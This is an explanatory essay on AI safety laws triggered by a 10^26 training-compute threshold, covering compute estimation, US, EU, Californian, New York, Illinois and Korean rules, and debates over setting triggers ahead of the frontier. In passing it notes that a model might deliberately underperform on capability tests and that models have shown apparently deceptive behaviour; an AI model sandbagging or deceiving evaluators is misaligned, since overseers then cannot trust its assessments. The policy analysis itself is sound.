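# AI safety laws whose trigger lies above every existing system

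## Training-compute triggers and the laws that set them above existing models

Some AI safety laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. The US government introduced that threshold in an executive order of October 2023, when, by the best outside estimates, the largest model had been trained with about a fifth of that amount. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since written the same number into law.

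People disagree about what a safety duty does before any model reaches the training-compute threshold that triggers it. The duty might lead developers to prepare early, since they know their own plans long before the public does. It might instead reward them for stopping just short of the threshold. Or better methods might let them build dangerous models with far less computation, so that the models lawmakers had in mind never reach it. Judging these possibilities requires knowing what the threshold counts, what duties each law attaches to it, and whether it was above every existing model when the law was made. For the later laws, at least one existing model had probably already reached the threshold by then.

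### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations. The American laws also count operations on whole numbers, so a developer can't lower its total by switching formats.

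FLOP here always means a total number of operations. Chip makers quote speed, in operations per second, and the two are easy to confuse. Lawyer Andrew Eichen's otherwise careful guide to the Korean law gives its threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would take roughly a hundred billion of the chips that developers used in 2024. The American order of 2023, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), used both quantities, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to bring a model to the 10^26 threshold.

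The usual way to estimate training compute needs only two facts about a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

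Suppose a developer trains a model with 4×10^11 active parameters (400 billion) on 4×10^13 tokens (40 trillion). Training takes 6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^13 = 9.6×10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold. The calculation uses active parameters because many large models route each token through only some of their parameters, and the rest do no arithmetic for that token. An outsider who used the total parameter count for such a model could overestimate the compute several times over. The same model would reach the threshold with 41.7 trillion tokens, about four per cent more, and nobody outside the company is likely to know the token count that precisely.

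The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and by the length of the run. This method also gives a rough idea of the cost. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024), a paper on their use in regulation, assumes a price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100, then the standard training chip. If an H100 sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, around 40 per cent of its rated speed, then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $125 million, excluding salaries and experiments before the final run.

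Developers calculate a model's training compute themselves before they start, since a run on that scale ties up tens of thousands of chips. Heim counts this among the main attractions of the measure, because nobody can calculate a test score before the model exists. A law can therefore impose duties while a model is still being planned.

The six-times rule describes the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, but it fits later stages less well. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Producing the attempts also takes computation, about two operations per active parameter for each token, and a developer may discard most of the attempts. How much of this computation counts towards a legal threshold depends on the law's wording, which varies from law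 to law.

### When a duty is dormant

A dormant duty is a legal duty that applies to no one because no existing system meets its trigger, the condition that must hold before the duty applies. The threshold is the number in that condition. A dormant duty starts to apply when somebody builds a large enough model, and no one can say in advance when that will happen.

A trigger set above every existing model is different from a duty with a delayed start. Illinois will require certain AI companies to commission yearly audits from 1 January 2028. Those companies already exist and know when the duty begins. The delay gives them time to prepare, and its length does not depend on the size of their models.

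A duty whose threshold lies above every existing model also differs from one whose threshold models have already passed. The second kind may once have been dormant, or lawmakers may have copied the number from an older text without noticing how far the industry had moved. Either way, it now binds somebody. A single law can combine a threshold that the largest models already exceed on the day it is signed with duties that start a year later.

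Several of the texts cover training runs that a company has begun or only planned, as well as finished models, so a duty can bind a company even while every publicly known model is below the threshold. The claim that no existing model meets the threshold is therefore weaker than the claim that the duty applies to no one, and outsiders can usually check only the weaker claim.

### The executive order of 2023 and the EU's lower number

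President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order's definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

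The companies had to describe any "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it from attack. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and what protected those weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. These requirements did not limit what a company could build or release.

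The order left the exact technical conditions to the Secretary. Until the Secretary set them, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations for any model, or more than 10^23 for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. In April 2024, within six months of the order's signing, Heim wrote that no publicly known model met the general threshold but that one appeared to meet the biological one. The duty tied to the biological threshold therefore probably already applied to that model.

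The order defined an operation in detail, including the format of the numbers, but neither its definitions nor its reporting clause specified whether later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on extra data) counts toward the compute total. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, sets a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, which Heim quotes, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though its provider can try to rebut this. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

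European legislators set their threshold below the training compute of models that people were already using. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced the week of the agreement, at about 5×10^25. The duties did not begin until August 2025 because legislators gave providers until then, not because no model was large enough.

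### California's vetoed bill and its statute

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. By the arithmetic above, the two conditions nearly coincided at 2024 prices. They would have diverged as chips improved, because 10^26 operations would cost less and a model could pass the compute threshold without reaching the cost threshold.

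Many of the bill's duties applied before training, so a developer had to know in advance whether a planned model would cross the threshold. Before training a model above it, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or an attack on infrastructure. The bill forbade release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It also required annual outside audits from 2026.

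Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties for it. With less than that, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original. The bill's definition of fine-tuning mentioned only models that were already covered, so it was unclear what would happen if a developer trained its own model a little more and took it from just below 10^26 operations to just above.

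Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, returned the bill unsigned on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things to a test based on cost and computation. The bill thus never created a duty, dormant or otherwise. Had Newsom signed it, no publicly known model would have met its trigger. Gemini Ultra was still the largest by Epoch AI's estimates, at about half the threshold. Meta had published a figure of 3.8×10^25 for its Llama 3.1 model that July, one of the few recent cases in which a large developer gave the number itself. (The six-times rule gives the same answer: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens.)

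Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost condition and required much less. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The act requires any "frontier developer", meaning one with a model above 10^26, to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leave staff free to report dangers. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A "large frontier developer", meaning one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar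 year, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, but developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

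The revenue condition applies in addition to the compute condition. A company with $10 billion in revenue but no model above 10^26 operations, finished or in training, has no obligations under SB 53.

SB 53 is much clearer than its predecessors about which compute counts. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The model in the worked example was trained with 9.6×10^25 FLOP. If its developer then uses 5×10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.01×10^26 and the model is a frontier model under the act. Under the executive order, a company could have argued that the reinforcement learning did not count.

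The definition does not mention compute used for abandoned runs, or for a model that writes training material for another. It is also unclear how the definition applies when a small company fine-tunes a very large model that somebody else trained and released. On one reading, the original run counts towards the small company's total, so a few days of fine-tuning would make it a frontier developer.

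SB 53 also covers models that are still being trained. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The ban on misleading statements and the protection for staff therefore apply from the first day of the training run. The developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model.

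### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began closer to SB 1047. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that replaced much of its text with California's. The legislature passed the amendments early in 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's 10^26 threshold, counting rule and $500 million revenue level almost word for word, and moves the law's start date to 1 January 2027.

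New York's law differs from California's in the duties it imposes. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office every two years and pay a share of that office's running costs. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Accredited universities in New York are exempt for academic research, whatever the size of the model.

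Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 10^26 threshold, counting rule and revenue level. It differs slightly on unfinished models. A developer qualifies by starting to train with the necessary computing power, and the text omits the wording about what a company "intends to use".

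In Illinois, the requirement to file a disclosure with the state and the whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither New York's duties nor those of Illinois bind anybody, because they have not yet taken effect, regardless of the size of existing models.

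### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026) entry. Most of the act promotes the domestic industry, but a smaller part imposes duties, including some on what Korean officials call high-performance AI. The act left the threshold for these high-performance AI duties to a decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft decree in November 2025 and took comments until 22 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

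The ministry settled on 10^26 operations, with the American precedent in mind. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the rule as cumulative compute of "at least" 10^26 operations, where the American texts have "greater than", a difference that will not matter in practice. The important difference is that compute is only one of three conditions a system must meet under the Korean rule. The system must also represent state-of-the-art technology and have the potential for a wide and significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights. A model that used 10^26 operations two years ago and has since fallen behind could arguably drop out of the Korean class, which cannot happen under the American state laws because a model above their threshold stays above it.

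The duties go further than California's in several places. Eichen lists a risk management programme covering the system's whole life, with documents updated every quarter, and assessors independent of the company's development and marketing teams. A developer must run a monitoring and response system for safety incidents and notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning of one. It must submit documentation of these measures within three months of determining that its system meets the criteria, a determination it initially makes itself. The duties extend to foreign companies whose systems affect people in Korea, so whether the law is dormant depends on models worldwide, not only Korean ones.

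The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters, describes a grace period of at least one year during which the ministry will generally delay investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The detailed rules were still unfinished in August 2026, when the industry association BSA commented on a draft notice about how developers should carry out the safety duties and asked the ministry to postpone it (BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026)).

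On the day the act took effect, Jie (2026) reported in the Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the ministry's criteria. This makes the Korean safety duty the clearest case of a duty that, by the government's account, does not yet apply to any model. That account is hard to reconcile with what outsiders believed about the largest models of 2025.

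### How the number compared with the largest models

The table compares each instrument's trigger with the training compute of the largest model at the time. Except for the figure Meta published, the compute figures for these models are outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Instrument | Adoption and start | Threshold | Largest model at adoption, by outside estimates | Dormant at adoption? |
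|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for biological data | GPT-4, about 2×10^25 | Yes for finished general models; the biological duty probably live by April 2024 |
| AI Act (EU) | Agreed December 2023; duties from August 2025 | Over 10^25 | Gemini Ultra, about 5×10^25 | No, but with a delayed start |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | Gemini Ultra, about 5×10^25 | Never law; no known model would have met it |
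| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Grok 4, about 5×10^26 | Probably not |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, amended 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Grok 4, about 5×10^26 | Probably not, but with a delayed start |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026; starts 2027 and 2028 | As in SB 53 | At least as large as Grok 4 | Probably not, but with a delayed start |
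| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Passed 26 December 2024; in force with its decree 22 January 2026 | At least 10^26, plus two further conditions | Gemini Ultra at passage; Grok 4 when the decree took effect | Yes in the government's view; doubtful on compute alone |

The change came in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim's explainer on the Californian law, plots Epoch AI's training-compute estimates for these models and Grok 4 against the state's threshold. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were each trained with several times 10^26 operations.

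The estimate for Grok 3 is fairly reliable because xAI publicised the cluster it built for training, which had 100,000 H100 chips at first and more later. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4×10^14 operations per second for 90 days, the total is about 3×10^26. The length of the run and the efficiency of the chips are guesses, but together they would have to overstate the total by a factor of three to bring the model down to the threshold. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is less certain because OpenAI disclosed much less about the hardware behind it.

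When Newsom signed California's SB 53, its compute threshold was probably no longer above every existing model, since at least one company, and likely two, had already trained models that exceeded it. The threshold had been well ahead of the industry in 2023, but a handful of models had since passed it. For developers still below it, the duty lay in the future, so the same questions about preparation and avoidance arise for them. The New York and Illinois laws borrowed California's definition afterwards, so their thresholds are not above every existing model either.

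The executive order may also have been less dormant in its last months than it seemed. xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after Trump revoked the order. A training run of that size takes months to carry out and longer to plan, and the order covered planned training. If the estimate of Grok 3's training compute is right, at least one company had a reportable project in 2024, when commentators were still correctly saying that no known model had reached 10^26 operations.

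The Korean government may have based its belief that no existing model was covered on the two conditions unrelated to compute, although it would be odd to maintain that none of the largest models of 2025 was state of the art. Officials may instead have disregarded estimates that no developer had confirmed. Jie's report gives no figures or reasoning, so either explanation is possible. The ministry's view matters a good deal in practice, since the ministry enforces the act and is unlikely to look for covered models if it thinks there are none.

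These compute figures are guesswork because, as Heim notes, researchers publish training compute with their results less often than they used to. The likely reason is that companies see a competitive advantage in keeping the figure private. The estimates can be too high or too low.

The laws require little disclosure of training compute. SB 53 requires transparency reports to include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. Developers below the threshold don't have to publish anything. From 2027, New York's new office must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will show which companies consider themselves above the threshold, but not by how much or with which model.

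## The case for setting the trigger ahead of the frontier

Defenders of safety laws that cover no existing model argue that these laws still serve a purpose because they target future models. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

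The argument for such a law combines five claims. Risk tends to rise with scale, so the next generation of models deserves scrutiny that the present one may not. Legislatures are slow, so they have to act before the danger arrives. A duty that binds nobody today is easier to pass and imposes little burden if the danger never comes. Developers who can see a duty coming have time to prepare for it. And developers can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, but not its capabilities. The third claim is the weakest, at least when the trigger is an amount of training compute.

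### Larger models and larger risks

The link between compute and danger has several steps. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink steadily as developers use more compute to train it, a pattern described by scaling laws. Smaller errors tend to go with better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend, and people rely on it more. Heim and Leonie Koessler, his co-author on the 2024 thresholds paper, accept that every step is imprecise, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

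They still think a regulator can use scale to predict where surprises will occur. In mid-2024 they put the most advanced models, known as the frontier, at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. They thought models above that range mattered most because nobody had yet seen what such a model could do. They argue that a regulator that chooses 10^26 should do so because it believes no current model has worrying capabilities, even after its developer has improved it with fine-tuning and better prompting.

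Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the month after Newsom's veto, turns this into a procedure for handling "anticipated" risks. These come from abilities that models lack today but may soon have, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. The regulator sets the threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below the amount expected for GPT-5. Developers test every model above the threshold. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator raises it and waits for the next generation of models.

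State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended its threshold in much the same way. According to SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, he told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in a letter that developers had already tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous capabilities. The bill could therefore exclude those models.

Some dangerous models are small, however. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When its users told it to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical agents. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker goes further and doubts that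 compute tracks risk well enough to be useful at all. Defenders of compute thresholds reply that specialised tools need their own rules, like the executive order's lower threshold for biological models. In 2024 they could also fairly say that the most capable general-purpose language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

A harder problem is that models improve after training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. GPT-4, trained with about 2×10^25 operations, needed a fivefold gain to match an unenhanced model trained with 10^26. A regulator might therefore clear a model one year and find the next that new techniques had made it as capable as the models the regulator was worried about, even though its training compute never crossed the threshold.

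Heim and Koessler reply that enhancements also help larger models, so the largest should stay ahead, and that a regulator can leave a margin of "an order of magnitude or so" below the level that worries it. But with that margin, a regulator worried about 10^26 would set its threshold at 10^25, the EU's number. A cautious version of the argument from scale therefore supports a threshold that is not ahead of the frontier.

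### A filter before closer examination

Heim and Koessler care less about the exact number than about what should happen when a model crosses it. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter, more provisional duties. When a model crosses a compute threshold, its developer should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

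Suppose a company plans a training run of 2×10^26 operations. It tells the regulator and protects the model's weights from the first day, since it can't yet know whether they will be worth stealing. Once the model exists, the company tests it for dangerous capabilities. Stricter safeguards follow if it finds any; otherwise, it may relax the security it adopted as a precaution.

Regulators in other fields also use a simple threshold to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, identified by a count of 45 million monthly users, to assess the risks they create. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want the threshold to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", though Heim is a co-author,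 so this is hardly independent support.

The filter is a good answer to one popular complaint. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, asked on a podcast in 2024 what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, the developer of such a model would have to test and report on it, and could then release it unless the tests found something bad. The executive order fits this scheme well because it mostly required reports. SB 1047 fits less well because its shutdown and safety-protocol duties applied to every covered model, even if it proved harmless.

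The filter argument doesn't determine how high the threshold should be. If crossing it brings only tests and paperwork, a regulator could set it low enough to cover today's largest models at modest cost. The case for setting it above all of them also depends on Wiener's claim that developers had already tested existing models and found them safe enough. That claim was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but not certain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm under the bill and answered "Possible, but unlikely."

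### Legislating before the danger is visible

The committee also quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". AI develops faster than policy, nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and once one developer builds a capability, others soon reproduce it.

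Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, but the state had no frontier safety duties in force until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost two years later. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which is about fourteenfold over that period. The largest known model in early 2024 had used about 5×10^25 operations, so legislators would have needed a threshold of about 7×10^26 to be sure it was still ahead of the frontier when the duties began. They chose 10^26. Some proposals named 10^27, as Pistillo and colleagues note, but no legislature adopted it. The slowness of legislatures therefore supports a much higher threshold than the one enacted.

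Acting early also means writing rules for systems that nobody has seen. The committee conceded that the compute threshold could be wrong in either direction. Better data and design might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, or 10^26 models might prove harmless and overwhelm the regulator once models a hundred times larger existed. The committee's remedy was to let a new state agency reset the threshold from 2027. The executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, later told California, in comments on a draft state report, that a capable body to keep coverage up to date was "a critical design consideration" for any such policy, whatever its trigger. Passing the law early and letting an agency adjust the threshold is sensible, but it only works if the agency exists and uses its power.

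### If-then commitments and the price of a dormant duty

Much of the thinking behind dormant duties comes from if-then commitments, a proposal for AI companies. A developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release, or even further development, if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

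His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The "if" is met when a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably block determined attempts to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. A developer that can't do this should not even keep the model. Developers can't run the real experiment, so they use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and act when the results suggest the capability is close.

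A trigger set ahead of the frontier is politically attractive because people can sign the same commitment without agreeing on whether or when AI will reach the triggering capability. Those who expect it within a year expect serious safeguards within a year, while those who think it will never come expect to pay only for some testing.

A compute threshold offers sceptics a worse deal than Karnofsky's example does. In his example the condition is the danger itself, so a sceptic who is right never has to adopt the safeguards. Training runs pass 10^26 operations once budgets are large enough, whether or not the resulting models are dangerous, so a sceptic who is entirely right about the danger still has to comply. Using the threshold only as a filter, as Transformer also recommends, fixes most of this problem, because crossing it then requires little more than tests. A company that can afford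 a $100 million training run can afford those tests.

California's experience gives little support to the claim that duties pass more easily when they bind no existing system. SB 1047 passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, but the California Chamber of Commerce, other trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it even though it covered no known model. Midha (2024), of Andreessen Horowitz, warned in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that developers would have to certify their models before training began. Investors fund future models, so the exemption for present ones did little to reassure them. SB 53, which required much less, became law a year later even though at least one company had probably already passed its threshold. Two bills can't settle the matter, but they suggest that legislators and companies care more about what a duty requires than about when it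 starts to bind.

Karnofsky's later experience leading the revision of Anthropic's safety policy supports the same conclusion. Karnofsky (2026) observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, in the current political climate, it is much easier to require what AI companies already do than what none of them does yet. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments. He wanted companies to try them voluntarily first, with regulation following once the practices had matured, perhaps in about two years. That timetable is hard to reconcile with the view that legislators must act before anyone knows what works.

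Another worry is that people make conditional promises because they don't expect to have to keep them. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments a reasonable person might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI systems showed apparently deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and that no pause followed. But nobody had made those commitments. If anything, the example favours putting the condition into law, where a developer can't quietly forget it.

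### Time to prepare

Some safeguards take years to build. Protecting model weights from capable thieves, for example, requires many separate measures, and one weak point can defeat the rest. A company that knows it will need such safeguards can forecast when it will reach the relevant capability and plan its hiring around that date. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the company's own next set of requirements in time.

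A compute threshold makes this planning easier because developers schedule their own large training runs. A developer knows roughly when it will pass 10^26 operations, even if it doesn't know when its models will be able to help with a bioweapon.

Advance notice of a requirement can also do harm if companies can't meet it in time. Karnofsky now thinks requirements push a company forward when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's policy also implied a more distant level of protection, against attackers with a government's resources. He saw no plausible way to reach that level in time without something close to a pause in development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models fell short of the capabilities that would trigger it, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy that February and gave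 this incentive as part of its justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company also argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead.

A statute based on compute avoids some of these problems, because a company has less room to skew an operation count than a judgement about what its model could do, although it can still choose to train a smaller model. The law also binds competitors within the state's reach. But legislators still have to choose duties that developers can meet. Developers can clearly publish frameworks and report incidents, as SB 53 requires. A legal requirement to withstand a foreign intelligence service would probably lead to the same evasions as the voluntary commitment did.

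### Counting before training

The argument from measurement is the strongest of the five. Developers work out a model's total training compute in advance, so they can have their security in place when training begins. A cloud provider can check the total afterwards from the chip-hours it billed, without seeing the model's design or data. Capability tests come later, and Heim and Koessler also find them much less dependable. Researchers disagree about which tests to use, and no test can prove that a capability is absent. A company might choose tests it expects its model to pass, and a model might deliberately underperform.

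Before training, a law can sensibly apply only a size test, because no one can yet know a model's capabilities. An early version of SB 1047 exempted developers that could give reasonable assurance, before training, that their model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because developers could not train a model without first knowing something they could learn only by training it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found it confusing to require an assessment of a model that did not exist, and proposed deleting the exemption.

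However, the size of a training run has become harder to determine. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the first stage of training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of for a language model or similar system. SB 53 counts the later stages too, so a developer that decides on a large round of reinforcement learning only after seeing how its model performs may learn late that it will cross the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers can also use less computation in training and let the model do more each time somebody uses it.

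Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model, toward the threshold. It also suggests covering any model whose capabilities match those expected at the threshold, which it calls "a bit of a fudge". This last option would cover more of the models the law is meant for, but developers would no longer know beforehand whether the law applied to them, and that certainty was the main reason for using compute.

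### Foresight or relief for small developers

Safety advocates favour a high threshold so that the law is in place when a dangerous model arrives, while much of the industry and its allies favour one because it exempts small developers. In 2023 and 2024 the same threshold served both purposes, which helps explain why OpenAI and Microsoft both suggested compute thresholds in 2023, before any government had adopted one.

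In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in March 2024 that reaching 10^26 operations would cost about $104 million in computing, including a margin for failed runs, compared with about $10 million for 10^25. He thought that very few companies had spent the larger sum on a single run, but that many had spent more than the smaller one. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

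Supporters of compute thresholds say that critics overlook how thresholds protect smaller models. If a law relied on capability tests alone, every developer would have to test every new model, and Transformer argues that the expense would put many startups out of business. Yo Shavit and Joshua Achiam, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about compute thresholds in June 2026. Shavit defended them as protection for smaller models, and Achiam rejected them.

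Whether the threshold is lenient depends on what would replace it. It is a generous exemption compared with a duty to test everything, but if the alternative is no law, it is a burden that reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. That is why Horowitz, who speaks for startups, was not reassured by it. A legislature that mainly wants to spare small companies can do so directly by looking at their revenue. In July 2025, California legislators added a revenue condition to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", in the words of the California State Assembly analysis, apparently because they did not trust the compute threshold to do that on its own.

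The two motives diverged during the drafting of SB 1047. The bill originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others with similar capabilities. In June 2024 the $100 million cost condition replaced the capability clause. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, it would buy about 4×10^26 by 2028, and a developer could train a model with that many operations without coming under the law.

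This was an improvement for anyone worried about startups, since the law would still cover only the richest developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, saw it as a serious loss for safety, because models outside the law would grow stronger as computing got cheaper and better methods got more out of each operation. He took some comfort in expecting the leading companies to spend far more than $100 million soon, so that the law would still catch the most advanced models first. Transformer's essay, which appeals to both foresight and the protection of startups, mentions in a footnote that the threshold might need to rise to stay focused on the frontier, or fall because dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller models, but it doesn't settle the question.

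## The case for a lower trigger or a different kind of trigger

Critics of the 10^26 threshold agree that it picks out the wrong models but disagree on the remedy. Some would lower the number enough to cover models already in use. Others think training compute is a poor sign of danger at any level, and some of them would base the trigger instead on the developer's spending or on what its models can do in tests.

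Two imaginary companies make these proposals easier to compare. The first has thirty employees and $20 million in revenue. It spends about $4 million, at 2024 prices, to train a model with 3×10^24 FLOP, and the model turns out to be as good at breaking into computers as any in the world. The second has $50 billion in revenue and spends $250 million to train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, but the model is worse than ones its rivals give away. A safety law should cover the first company's model and has little reason to cover the second's, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the second's.

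### Lowering the threshold

The first draft of South Korea's decree, published in September 2025, set the trigger at 10^26. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min objected that this was ten times the European figure, "ensuring very few models will ever meet the criteria". Min thought the high trigger helped neutralise the law, as did the government's decisions to postpone fines, keep their maximum very low and add nothing to the act's list of high-risk uses. Min called the result largely an "empty shell". When the act took effect in January 2026, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported critics' warnings that it "risks becoming symbolic".

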